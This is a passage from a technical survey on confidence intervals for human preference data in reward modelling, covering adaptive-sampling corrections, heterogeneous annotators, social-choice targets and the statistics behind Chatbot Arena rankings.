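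The loss of precision can be modest. For example, suppose two batches each have 1,000 labels and win rates near 50%, with the first split evenly between the arms and the second split 100 to 900. The standard error is 0.032 in the first batch, 0.053 in the second and 0.0280 after combining them. Pooling all the labels would give 0.0244, so the batched interval is about 15% wider than the standard one.

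The 2020 theory keeps the number of batches fixed while each batch grows, so it doesn't give a sufficient batch size. In practice, a batch's usefulness depends on how often the rarer arm appears in it. If one arm has a 10% chance of being chosen on each of 25 draws, it appears 2.5 times on average. It is absent from 7% of such batches, and those batches provide no estimate of Δ. Dividing a campaign into many small batches is also risky because small errors in the normal approximation can add up.

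For a Bradley–Terry model, one can fit a logistic regression in each batch and standardise the estimated contrast in the same way. This requires each batch to have sufficient data to estimate the contrast without the other batches. A weekly batch of a few thousand labels is not sufficient for an arbitrary contrast among 4,096 features, so the method suits campaigns that repeatedly test a few chosen contrasts.

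Batching also protects against some kinds of drift. Suppose responses A and B each beat the reference 60% of the time in the first week, but annotators become stricter and both rates fall to 50% in the second. If the campaign splits its 1,000 weekly labels evenly in the first week and gives A 900 of them in the second, the pooled win rates are 53.6% for A and 58.3% for B. A appears worse by almost two standard errors, although the two were equally good in both weeks. Comparing them within each week shows no difference.

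The interval for Δ remains valid if both arms drift by the same amount, because the shift cancels within each batch. A single interval for either arm's win rate is no longer valid, because that rate changes between batches. If Δ itself changes, each batch still gives an interval for its own Δ, but the combined formula estimates a weighted average of these values, with weights that depend on the campaign's history. An analyst could still test whether Δ was zero in every batch.

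### Why the square root stabilises the score

In 2021 Zhang and colleagues extended the theory to logistic regression and other estimates that maximise a sum over the data. Their method uses all the labels in one fit and changes how much each label counts. Let pₜ(q) be the probability, given the history, that the campaign chooses query q at step t. Let e(q) be the probability of q under an evaluation distribution fixed in advance. The label from query qₜ gets the weight

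Wₜ = √(e(qₜ)/pₜ(qₜ)),

and the estimate θ̂ solves Σₜ Wₜ(Yₜ − σ(θ̂ᵀzₜ))zₜ = 0. This is the linear Bradley–Terry model with a different weight on each label.

Under a correct model, the score sₜ = (Yₜ − σ(θ*ᵀzₜ))zₜ has mean zero given the query and the history. The weight is known once the campaign has chosen the query, so the weighted score Wₜsₜ also has mean zero. Its variance given the history is an average over the possible queries:

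E[Wₜ²sₜsₜᵀ | Hₜ₋₁] = Σ_q pₜ(q) × (e(q)/pₜ(q)) × E[ssᵀ | q] = Σ_q e(q) E[ssᵀ | q].

The query probability cancels, leaving the variance of the score under the evaluation distribution, which is the same at every step and in every repetition. The martingale central limit theorem requires the normalized sum of these variances to converge to a constant, and the weights ensure this even if the query probabilities never converge.

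Any other power of the ratio would leave some dependence on the history. Suppose a campaign chooses between two pairs at each step and the evaluation distribution gives each pair a probability of one half. The table shows the variance that the first pair contributes per step, as a multiple of the variance of one of its scores.

| Probability of querying the first pair | No weight | Square-root weight | Full ratio as weight |
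|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

Reweighting makes the interval somewhat wider. If the probability for the first pair is 50% for half the campaign and 10% for the rest, the standard error for that pair's contrast is 7% larger than without weights. If it rises to 90% instead, the increase is about 1%. When the noise variance is constant, Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing the evaluation distribution that keeps the weights as close to 1 as possible. If the model is correct, this choice affects only the interval's width, because every evaluation distribution gives the same θ*.

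### From the whole parameter to one contrast

The weights stabilise the noise but not the curvature C = Σₜ Wₜσ(θ*ᵀzₜ)(1 − σ(θ*ᵀzₜ))zₜzₜᵀ, which still depends on which queries the campaign chose. The sum of the weighted scores, S, satisfies C(θ̂ − θ*) ≈ S and is approximately normal with a known variance, which gives a confidence ellipsoid for the whole parameter vector. The error in a single contrast zᵀθ̂ is approximately zᵀC⁻¹S. It need not be normal, because the coefficients zᵀC⁻¹ depend on the history and can be correlated with S.

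The proven interval for a contrast therefore comes from projection, which means taking the range of θᵀz over all θ in the ellipsoid. With Ĉ computed at θ̂ and Ĵ = Σₜ Wₜ²p̂ₜ(1 − p̂ₜ)zₜzₜᵀ, the interval is

θ̂ᵀz ± k√(zᵀĈ⁻¹ĴĈ⁻¹z).

For 95% coverage, k² is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per feature, so k is 1.96 for one feature, 3.55 for six and 65 for 4,096. When there are several features, the theorem doesn't justify using the usual 1.96, which would make the interval much narrower.

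Unlike the standard interval, the projected one has uniform large-sample coverage, even with exact or near ties. This guarantee requires the number of steps to be fixed in advance and the ratios e/p to stay between two positive constants. Prompts and potential labels must also follow the same distribution at every step, independently of the past.

That last condition rules out campaigns like Anthropic's, in which the chosen reply became part of the next prompt. Even with square-root weights, the score variance still depends on the history through the prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe a correction that also weights by the probability of moving from one prompt to the next, but an analyst would rarely know that probability.

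### What the 2021 simulations found

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a bandit with two actions and two context variables, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 5. The fitted model had six parameters. In the main experiments the two actions were equally good in every context, which is the hardest case for the standard interval. Thompson sampling chose the actions, with each action's probability kept between 5% and 95%. They ran each simulation 5,000 times and built 90% confidence regions for binary rewards with a logistic model and for continuous rewards with a linear model.

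In both settings, the unweighted regions covered the truth significantly less than 90% of the time, and longer campaigns did not improve coverage. The weighted regions had reliable coverage. For the three parameters describing the difference between the actions, the projected regions covered the truth more often than necessary but had similar volume to the unweighted regions. Regions without the projection adjustment also performed well, despite the lack of a proof.

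The comparison with the 2011 self-normalised bound used only the linear setting. The bound's regions had reliable coverage but were very conservative, and the weighted regions were significantly smaller. The bound's theorem did not guarantee this coverage, because the noise came from a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, whose tails are heavier than the theorem allows. Online debiasing also gave larger regions than weighting did, and its coverage was very sensitive to the choice of λ.

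### Online preference learning with a settling rule

Lu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback*, present a method designed for preference data that leaves the labels unweighted. They compare language models while learning which one is best for each prompt. They use a Bradley–Terry model in which language model i has its own parameters θᵢ and a score of xᵀθᵢ on a prompt represented by the vector x.

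Their sampling scheme has two stages. In the first, step t compares a random pair of language models with probability 1/t^α, where α is a constant. Otherwise, it picks the model with the highest estimated score for the current prompt and compares it with a random opponent. The second stage always compares the highest-scoring model with a random opponent. After each step, the method refits the parameters to all the labels so far. In the second stage, this fit includes a penalty that pulls the estimates toward zero, and a single correction step removes this bias before the method computes intervals. This step is also called debiasing, but it corrects for the penalty rather than for adaptive queries.

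The main inference theorem establishes that each model's corrected parameter estimate is asymptotically normal as the number of steps and the number of language models grow. It assumes that every language model is the best choice for a varied enough set of prompts. It also assumes that near ties for first place are rare, in the sense that the probability that the gap between a model and its best rival is smaller than δ is at most a constant times δ. Together with a long enough first stage, these assumptions make the information stabilize even though the queries depend on past labels. The theorem relies on this stability, whereas the methods above are designed to work without it.

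These assumptions exclude cases that cause problems elsewhere. Two language models with the same parameters would tie on every prompt, which violates the condition on gaps. A language model that is never the best choice violates the condition on variety.

In simulations with five and ten items, the coverage of the 95% intervals, estimated from 500 repetitions, approached 95% as labels accumulated. The true parameters made each item best equally often, so the simulations didn't test near ties between items. The theory doesn't explain why such short campaigns were enough. For the five-item design, the formula for the first stage gives about 1.6 billion steps, ignoring an unspecified constant, but the simulation used 200.

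Lu and colleagues then ranked LLaMA-1, LLaMA-2, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini on 100 anatomy questions, using preferences from GPT-4 rather than humans. Over 5,000 steps, GPT-4o mini ranked above the other four, and GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 ranked above Alpaca and LLaMA-1. One model ranks above another if its estimated score is higher on more than 95% of the questions, so the weaker models were probably best on very few, which makes the variety assumption less plausible. Five models and 100 questions also give only 1,000 distinct queries, so the experiment must have repeated many of them, and GPT-4's repeated judgements may not be independent.

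The experiment measured how quickly the method found good models and how close its estimates came to those from all available comparisons. It did not measure coverage, so the results support the sampling scheme more than they support the intervals.

### What the campaign has to supply

All these methods need a correct conditional mean, which means the predicted probability must equal the true one for each query, not just on average. Otherwise, the noise in the debiasing formula no longer has mean zero, and different batches may estimate different contrasts. Square-root weights can also change the quantity being estimated.

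To use the weights, the campaign must also record pₜ(q) and keep it away from zero wherever e(q) is positive. A deterministic rule, such as always querying the pair with the largest standard error, gives one query probability 1 and the rest probability 0. The cancellation in the variance formula then fails for every query the rule excludes. Online debiasing doesn't need these probabilities and can work with a deterministic rule such as UCB if the campaign still explores enough. Batching can also work with fixed lists of queries, as long as every list tests the contrast of interest.

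For responses written by a language model, the query probability may include the probability of the text itself. If developers retrain the model between batches and the log-probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in a 200-token response changes by 0.05 in the same direction, the probability of the whole response changes by a factor of about 22,000. The ratios can therefore become extreme. Developers can avoid this by generating a fixed pool of responses first and randomising only which pairs they query.

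Adding randomness to a deterministic rule satisfies the formal condition, but it may not preserve the benefit of choosing queries actively. Suppose a pool contains 10,000 equally informative pairs, and each query uses the rule's pair 90% of the time and a random pair otherwise. With a uniform evaluation distribution, a label on the rule's pair gets a weight of about 0.01, and a label on any other pair gets about 3.2. The resulting interval is only about 3% narrower than one computed from the random 10% of labels alone.

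## From 2023: annotators who differ, and what one reward model estimates

Debiasing, batching and reweighting all need a fitted model that gives the right choice probability for every query. This requirement can fail when annotators differ, even if each follows a Bradley–Terry model exactly, because an average of logistic curves is not a logistic curve. Several papers between 2023 and 2026 worked out what a single reward model estimates in that case.

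### Noise and taste

Annotators who share a reward function may still differ in reliability, meaning how closely their choices follow it. Annotator j picks the first response with probability σ(βⱼΔ), where Δ is the shared reward contrast and βⱼ is the annotator's reliability. An annotator with βⱼ = 0 picks either response with equal probability, and one with a large βⱼ nearly always picks the better response. Annotators may also differ in values, in which case the probability is σ(Δⱼ) and the contrast itself varies from person to person, sometimes in sign.

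Differences in reliability alone can distort a contrast. Suppose half the annotators have reliability 2 and the other half answer at random, so the average reliability is 1. If the true contrast is 1, the reliable half choose the better response 88.1% of the time and the others 50%. The pooled win rate is 69.0%, which corresponds to a contrast of 0.80. If the true contrast is 3, the pooled win rate is 74.9% and the apparent contrast is 1.09. The apparent contrast cannot exceed log 3 = 1.10, however large the true contrast is, because the random half cast a quarter of all votes for the worse response. With 1,000 labels on the pair whose true contrast is 3, the standard interval runs from 0.95 to 1.23.

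No single correction factor fixes this, because the distortion grows with the contrast. For example, if three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the apparent contrast is 0.80 between the first and second and 1.05 between the second and third. These add up to 1.85, but the apparent contrast between the first and third is only 1.09. A Bradley–Terry model with one score per response can't reproduce all three contrasts, because the contrasts it implies always add up.

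If annotators differ only in reliability and nobody's reliability is negative, the better response still wins more than half the time, and two equally good responses split the votes evenly. An analyst who only wants to test whether two directly compared responses are tied can therefore pool the labels. Pooling can mislead when annotators differ in values, since a win rate of 50% may come from two groups with strong and opposite preferences.

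The two kinds of difference can be hard to tell apart. In the example with a true contrast of 3, half the annotators behave as if their contrast were 6 and the rest as if it were 0. The second half answer at random, but their labels on this pair would look the same if they were attentive and indifferent. Asking them about the same pair again doesn't help, because an indifferent annotator also chooses at random each time. Asking about other pairs helps, because an indifferent annotator may have firm opinions there, while an unreliable one still answers at random.

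### Several possible targets

In their survey, Liu and colleagues regard the choice of target as the central statistical problem with mixed annotators, ahead of fitting a richer model. An example in *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows how much that choice matters. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' preferences. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other topics to the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of customers prefer general advice to information on the grant by a contrast of 1, while the other 20% prefer the grant information by 10.

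| Target | Value for general advice over grant information | What the campaign must collect |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 58.5% | Labels from randomly drawn annotators |
| Average contrast | −1.2 | Enough labels per annotator, or per known group |
| Contrast within each group | 1 and −10 | Each annotator's group |
| Contrast for the worst-off group | −10 | Each annotator's group |

General advice is the better response by win rate but the worse one by average contrast. The win rate is much easier to estimate. It needs no reward model, and 400 independent labels give an ordinary confidence interval of about ±5 percentage points. With more than two responses, the analogous target is a response's win rate against a fixed reference set.

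The average contrast is hard to estimate even if the company knows everyone's income. A low-income customer with a contrast of −10 chooses general advice about once in 22,000 queries, so 1,000 labels from this group would probably all favour the grant information. If they all do, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the group's contrast is below −5.8, but it can't set a lower limit. If the other group's contrast is known to be 1, the company can conclude with the same confidence that the average is below −0.36, again with no lower limit.

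Both targets depend on whose preferences count. If the assistant is meant for a population in which half the students have low incomes, the relevant win rate for general advice is 36.6%. The company can reweight its labels to match that population only if it recorded income.

A robust aggregate, such as the reward of the worst-off group, also requires choosing a zero point for each group's rewards, because comparisons don't determine one. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that only an affine aggregate of the groups' rewards, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, can give the same ranking under every reward function consistent with the choices. Suppose one group gives two responses rewards of 2 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. The lowest reward is 0 for both responses. Adding 5 to the second group's rewards changes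 no choice probability, but it raises the first response's lowest reward to 2, so that response wins. Subtracting 5 instead makes the second response win. An analyst can remove this ambiguity by measuring every group's gain over the same reference response.

Even an average of annotators' rewards depends on a convention about scale. The Bradley–Terry model measures each annotator's reward in units of that annotator's own noise, so someone with mild preferences who answers consistently can have the same contrast as someone with strong preferences who answers erratically. The average therefore gives more weight to people who answer consistently, and comparisons cannot determine whether it should.

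### What a pooled fit ranks

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the day of the week or the criterion the annotator was asked to apply. They count random error as hidden context too, so an annotator whose full context was known would always choose the response with the higher utility.

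Their main theorem is that a Bradley–Terry fit to such data ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating the others. It assumes unlimited data, all pairs sampled equally often, and a separate score for each response, with a small penalty to keep the scores finite. Setting the derivative of the fitting objective to zero makes each response's fitted average win rate equal to its actual one, apart from the penalty's effect. A higher fitted score always means a higher fitted average win rate, so the scores rank responses in the same order as Borda count.

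*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count can reject a response that beats every other one head to head. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, with no random error. A beats each of the others with 60% of the votes. But B beats C every time and gets 40% against A, so its average win rate is 70% against A's 60%, and the fitted reward model ranks B first. As labels accumulate, that model's confidence interval for the difference between A and B will settle on values that favor B, although most annotators prefer A.

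Shirali and colleagues extend the theorem to responses drawn at unequal rates. The average win rate is then taken over the responses that the campaign sampled. They prove the result for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, and note that similar reasoning applies to reward models. In one of their examples, two equally large groups give three responses rewards of (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4). The average rewards are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second response is best. When the first two responses are sampled equally often, the pooled fit also ranks the second response first if the third makes up 2% of the samples, but ranks the first response first if the third makes up 4%. The ranking switches at about 3.7%, and collecting more labels doesn't prevent this.

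In another of their examples, one group strongly favours long summaries, a second strongly favours short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium length. The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it ranks first because it beats each of the others 50.3% of the time. A standard interval would need about 95,000 labels on one of these pairs before it typically excluded a tie. It would then correctly show that the medium summary wins more often, but it would not measure that summary's average reward.

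*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* attributes to Dai and Fleisig the point that an election has fixed candidates, whereas the candidates in a labelling campaign are responses from a language model that the campaign may retrain. Retraining can change the pooled ranking even if nobody's preferences change, because the ranking depends on which responses the campaign samples. An analyst who wants a stable target has to keep the reference responses fixed.

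Distributional preference learning, the method named in the 2023 paper's title, fits a distribution of scores to each response instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on Anthropic's data, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The method detected the hidden criterion. Penalising responses with a wide spread of scores also made the reward model much less likely to prefer a response that complied with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The spread measures disagreement in the labels and does not shrink as more labels are collected. It can't replace a standard error, because a response can have a wide spread of scores even when its average score is precisely estimated.

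### Why an average needs to know who answered

In the Pell Grant example, general advice would win 58.5% of the time if every customer preferred it by 0.34, just as it does with the two groups. The average contrast would then be 0.34 instead of −1.2. With one label from each anonymous annotator, the uniform population and the two-group population generate the same distribution of data, so no method can tell which average is right.

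Shirali and colleagues prove the general result that no method can learn the ranking of responses by average reward from anonymous comparisons, however many labels a campaign collects. The result applies when there are at least two responses, at least two types of annotator and choice probabilities that vary continuously with reward. An interval meant to cover the average contrast therefore has to rely on information about annotators or an assumption about how they differ.

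Linking two labels from the same person already helps. Asked the same question twice, the customers in the two-group population give the same answer 68.5% of the time, compared with 51.4% in the uniform population. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same annotator to estimate how much contrasts vary between people. They then replace the usual choice probability with

σ(m) + ½σ″(m)V,

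where m is the average contrast, V is its variance across annotators and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. This is a Taylor expansion around the average.

For the mixture of reliable and random annotators with a true contrast of 1, the average contrast is 1 and the variance is 1. The formula gives a win rate of 68.6%, close to the actual 69.0%, while σ(1) alone gives 73.1%. The formula fails when annotators differ too much. In the Pell Grant example, where the variance is 19.4, it returns a "probability" of 1.16. The correction improves the estimate of the average, but an interval built on it would need to allow for the remaining approximation error.

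Methods like DPO face a difficulty even when a campaign collects a label from every type of annotator on each query. For this setting, Shirali and colleagues give a training objective that converges to the policy with the highest average reward, subject to the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. However, it uses only the queries on which all types agree, and they prove that no direct objective of this kind can use the other queries and still converge to the right policy. Fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results avoids this problem but requires more training and storage.

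### Personal reward models

A separate model for each annotator needs more data than most annotators supply. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. One analysis extracted 42,306 comparisons, about 28 per person, from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. If all 28 tested one evenly matched contrast, that person's own estimate would have a standard error of 0.38. Pooling everyone's labels would reduce the standard error to about 0.01, but the result would describe the group. The pooled estimate predicts one person's contrast about as accurately as the personal estimate does when contrasts vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.38, and more accurately when they vary less.

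Park and colleagues propose two ways to personalise reward models with fewer labels from each annotator. The first assumes that all annotators respond to the same few features and differ only in how they weigh them. It learns the features from everyone's labels, then estimates only a few weights from each person's own. This requires annotators varied enough that their weights together span the feature space. The second method sorts annotators into clusters and fits one reward model to each cluster.

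For both methods, Park and colleagues prove bounds on the number of labels needed for a good policy, but these are not confidence intervals. An interval for one person's contrast would have to account for error in both the shared features and that person's weights. For clusters, it would also have to account for the use of the same labels to assign people to clusters.

Their alternative is to estimate individual reward models and combine them into one, using a family of social choice rules that satisfy six axioms. Any rule in the family other than a weighted average again needs a zero point for each annotator. They also study feedback in which annotators report a probability for each answer instead of picking one.

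Combining preferences gives annotators a reason to misreport them. An annotator who mildly prefers the grant information, say with a contrast of 0.5, would sincerely choose it 62% of the time but can influence the pooled model more by choosing it every time. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive for ordinary comparisons. For annotators who report probabilities, Park and colleagues design charges that make honest reporting each annotator's best strategy, under an assumed model of what annotators want. None of the intervals for reward models accounts for strategic labels, and repeated queries wouldn't expose them, because a strategic annotator looks unusually consistent.

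### Estimating reliability from annotators' traits

The 2025 method by Liu and colleagues keeps one shared reward function and lets only reliability vary. It is one of the few methods for mixed annotators that comes with a confidence interval for the reward. Each annotator has a list of recorded traits w, such as age and education, and chooses the first response with probability

σ(s(w)θᵀz), where s(w) = ψ₀(w) + γᵀψ(w).

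The scale function s, which the paper writes as σ_γ(x), maps an annotator's traits to their reliability. The functions ψ₀ and ψ are known, while θ and γ have to be estimated. An annotator with a negative scale tends to pick the worse response.

The known part ψ₀ must not be zero everywhere, because the labels depend only on the product of s(w) and θᵀz. Without ψ₀, doubling γ and halving θ would leave every probability unchanged. Reversing the signs of both would also leave the probabilities unchanged, so the data could not determine which of two responses is better. Adding ψ₀ fixes the scale and the sign by assumption. In the application to PRISM, ψ₀ is the first entry in the list of traits, and the units of every reward depend on that choice.

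Multiplying the two unknowns also complicates the fit. The negative log-likelihood is convex in θ when γ is fixed, and in γ when θ is fixed, so any minimum over one of them alone is global. But it is not generally convex in both together, so Liu and colleagues alternate between a gradient step for θ and one for γ that uses the new θ. The printed algorithm leaves ψ₀ out of both gradients, which must be a mistake because the model isn't identified without it.

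Their convergence theorem says that after K rounds, with high probability,

‖θ_K − θ*‖² + ‖γ_K − γ*‖² ≤ ρᴷb² + c log(1/δ)/((1 − ρ)n),

where ρ is below 1, b measures how far the starting values may lie from the truth, and c is an unspecified constant. The first term is the error from stopping early, and the second is sampling error. The theorem requires a start close enough to the true values, which nobody knows in advance. It also requires the two sets of parameters to be weakly coupled, so that an error in one has a limited effect on the gradient of the other. This condition contains another unspecified constant, which makes it hard to check for a particular dataset.

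If K grows fast enough relative to log n, the estimates have the same normal limit as maximum likelihood. Partition the information matrix into blocks for θ and γ. The variance of θ̂ is then the inverse of

I_θθ − I_θγ I_γγ⁻¹ I_γθ.

The subtracted term is the information lost by having to estimate reliability. For example, suppose two groups answer queries about a single contrast, and one group's reliability is known to be 1 while the other's is unknown. The second group's labels then contribute nothing to the estimate of the contrast, because any win rate in that group is consistent with any contrast of the right sign. With many features, those labels still help to estimate the ratios between contrasts, and only the overall scale has to come from the first group.

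Reliability in turn can only be estimated when some responses are better than others. If all contrasts were zero, reliable and unreliable annotators alike would choose each response half the time. The theory rules this case out, but if most contrasts in a campaign were small, the estimates of γ would be poor and the normal approximation would probably need more comparisons to become accurate.

In the simulations, the nominal 95% intervals for the parameters had average coverage between 94.8% and 95.8%, over 2,000 trials at each of three sample sizes. Intervals for the reward needed more labels to reach nominal coverage. With 400 labels, their coverage was still 92.2% or 92.3% at all four test points. The simulated reward has three parameters and the scale function has two. About half of the simulated annotators have a negative reliability, because the scale function takes the sign of a normally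 distributed trait. Pooling all the labels would cancel much of the signal, so modelling reliability is likely to help more in these simulations than with mostly careful annotators.

### Comparing responses and choosing cautiously

Liu and colleagues give a formula that adds the variances of two scores, and a bound for dependent responses that adds the two standard errors before squaring. If each score has a standard error of 0.4 and the correlation between their errors is 0.9, the difference has a standard error of 0.18, which a calculation using the feature difference z would give. The sum of variances gives 0.57 and the bound gives 0.8.

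Liu and colleagues call choosing the candidate with the highest lower bound "pessimistic best-of-N sampling". They prove that its average loss relative to the best candidate shrinks at a rate of 1/√n. Like the earlier bound by Zhu and colleagues, theirs depends on how well the labels cover the best responses. The proof requires a confidence region for the whole vector θ*. With the experiment's 2,048 features and 95% coverage, the lower bound must use a multiplier of about 46 on the standard error, so the theorem does not cover a lower bound that uses the usual 1.96.

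Pessimism raised the grades given by a second reward model in most experiments, but the number of candidates had a larger effect. For ordinary best-of-N, the average grade rose from 253 with 20 candidates to 295 with 40, then fell to 244 with 128. With lower bounds, it followed the same pattern, rising from 255 to 300 and then falling to 250. Choosing from more candidates should not make the result worse if the reward model ranks them correctly, so the fall suggests that a larger pool contains more responses that the reward model overrates. A lower bound protects against sampling error in θ̂, but it can't penalise a flaw that the features don't represent.

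### Intervals from the PRISM annotators

For the real-data analysis, Liu and colleagues took the first turn of each PRISM conversation and turned participants' scores into comparisons, with the higher-scored response as the winner. The fitted reliabilities rise with age. Relative to a baseline group, the coefficient is 0.188 for people aged 35 to 44 and 0.283 for those aged 55 to 64. Being somewhat familiar with language models adds 0.203, and fluent English adds 0.009, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.014.

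These intervals look too narrow. The interval for men, 0.050 to 0.057, implies a standard error of about 0.0018. One label's information about such a coefficient is at most a quarter of the squared reward contrast. Reaching that precision with 42,306 labels would therefore take a root-mean-square contrast of about 5, even in the most informative case, where every annotator is a man and both outcomes of each comparison are equally likely. The four scores printed in the paper's examples lie between −0.1 and 1.5, so they differ by at most 1.6. The theory also treats the comparisons as independent, though 1,500 people supplied them and several can come from one set of scores. Clustering by annotator would matter especially here because a trait varies only between people.

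The meaning of the coefficients is also uncertain, because a group with different values can look unreliable. Suppose most annotators have a contrast of 2 between accurate and inaccurate responses and 1 between long and short ones. A small minority agrees about accuracy but prefers short responses by 1. Both groups are equally consistent. If the campaign tests accuracy and length equally often and the majority determines the shared reward, the model assigns the minority a reliability of 0.45. A minority that disagreed about everything would get a negative reliability, which Liu and colleagues describe as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour.

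The limit theorem assumes that the linear reward is correct and shared by all annotators, and that the traits determine reliability exactly. If people with the same traits still differ in reliability, the original problem returns within each group. For example, in a group split evenly between reliabilities of 2 and 0, true contrasts of 1 and 3 would again be estimated as 0.80 and 1.09. The theorem also requires independently drawn observations, which excludes campaigns that choose queries or annotators in response to earlier labels.

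### Evidence on inconsistent raters

Annotators' traits may explain little of the variation in their reliability. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether demographic, political and psychological variables predict inconsistent ratings. The effects were small in data from 97 annotators, and results for PRISM were similar. Consistency varied more between topics than between people. Their measure of consistency is not the scale function s(w), but the finding casts doubt on any model that derives reliability from traits alone. In their survey, Liu and colleagues mention other work that lets reliability vary with the type of prompt.

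Individual annotators can be very inconsistent. One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, an annotator gave 100 to one request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safeguards and 0 to a reworded version. For three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. They argue that such answers often don't reflect any preference.

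A Bradley–Terry model treats each choice as a random draw, so it can accommodate answers that change at random. Such changes add noise and widen the interval. The difficulty is greater if inconsistent annotators also lean in a particular direction. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the less consistent half of the *PluriHarms* annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts.

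That last figure may combine two counts. The simulation behind it repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the rating exceeded 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing from only the more consistent half reversed the result for 17 prompts, and drawing from only the less consistent half reversed it for 11. The total, 28, would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If the figure does combine both counts, removing the less consistent half changed about 11% of the classifications.

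The measure of inconsistency is also indirect, because *PluriHarms* annotators did not rate the same prompt twice. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. Someone who sees differences in severity among privacy prompts will score as more inconsistent than someone who rates them all alike. The lower harm ratings in that half may therefore reflect a different view of harm. The data are also limited for reward modelling because US-based annotators rated English prompts on a numerical scale, whereas a reward model learns from comparisons between responses.

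If reliability and values are related in this way, modelling reliability changes what the model estimates as well as the width of the interval. Near a tie, a label from an annotator with reliability 2 carries 16 times as much information as one from an annotator with reliability 0.5. Suppose half of a population has reliability 2 and favours the first response by 1 before scaling by reliability, while the other half has reliability 0.5 and favours the second by 1. The average reward difference before scaling is zero, but a model that is given both reliabilities and assumes a shared reward estimates a difference of 0.78 in favour of the first response. Its interval narrows around that value as labels accumulate.

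## From 2024: intervals on public platforms that rank language models

Public voting platforms estimate one score for each language model instead of a reward for each response, but they fit the same likelihood as reward models do, using votes from a mixed public. The largest platform, now called Arena, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena. Its operator publishes the statistical method and some of the data, which makes it the best-documented use of these intervals.

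### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design. A visitor writes any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue for as many turns as they like before voting for one model, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. By January 2024, about 90,000 visitors had cast 243,000 votes on 50 models. Visitors cast an average of 2.7 votes each, so repeated votes from one person matter less than in a campaign with 40 contractors, unless a few enthusiasts vote very often. If 1% of visitors cast 100 votes each, and the scores of one visitor's votes had a correlation of 0.05, the true standard error would be about 1.7 times the one that assumes independence.

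The method doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model to be correct. Its target is the language model scores that best fit the true win probabilities when every pair of language models is equally common. Since the platform shows some pairs more often than others, the method weights each vote by 1/P, where P is the probability of showing that pair. Using the full weight rather than its square root keeps this target fixed when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. The intervals use the sandwich variance.

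Ties make the sandwich interval more useful here than in the earlier examples. If a tie between two evenly matched models counts as half a win, its prediction error is zero, but the standard formula gives it the same variance as any other vote. With a third of votes tied, the sandwich interval is 18% narrower than the standard one.

The paper's sampling rule shows a pair with probability proportional to

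√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1)),

where n is the number of votes on the pair so far and v is the estimated variance of its win rate per vote. This is the expected reduction in the standard error from one more vote. For a fixed v, doubling a pair's votes cuts its probability by a factor of about 2.8, so the rule keeps returning to neglected pairs.

The normal limit for the win rates requires the probability of sampling each pair to stay above a positive constant and to converge, which is a form of the stability condition. The sampling rule should satisfy this condition when the list of models is fixed. But platforms add models, which creates new pairs, and retire others, which reduces the sampling probabilities of their pairs to zero.

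To rank the models, Chiang and colleagues build a joint confidence set for all the scores. Each model's rank is 1 plus the number of models whose lower bound exceeds its upper bound. With 95% probability, no model then gets a worse rank than its true one. The bounds are wide because the joint set comes from the chi-squared distribution. For 50 models, they lie 8.1 standard errors from each estimate, while 50 separate intervals with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate among them, would extend only 3.3. The paper also reports uncorrected intervals.

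Adaptive sampling made little difference to the precision of the published scores. In a simulation based on real votes, random sampling needed 54% more votes than the adaptive rule to estimate the win rates to a given precision, but only 5% more to estimate the scores.

### What the operator had changed by late 2026

Chiang and colleagues wrote that they had chosen sandwich intervals over the bootstrap, but according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the leaderboard used the bootstrap until July 2025. LMArena then switched to a closed-form formula from the same large-sample theory as sandwich intervals, and the new intervals were nearly identical to the bootstrap ones. At the same time, LMArena began to weight votes in inverse proportion to how often they appear, and it reported wider intervals and more ties as a result.

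The increase can be large when votes are very uneven. Suppose voters compare a model with one opponent 1,000 times and with another 10 times, and both opponents have known strengths equal to the model's own. If both opponents get the same total weight, the standard error of the model's score is five times what it would be without weights, because ten votes carry half the weight.

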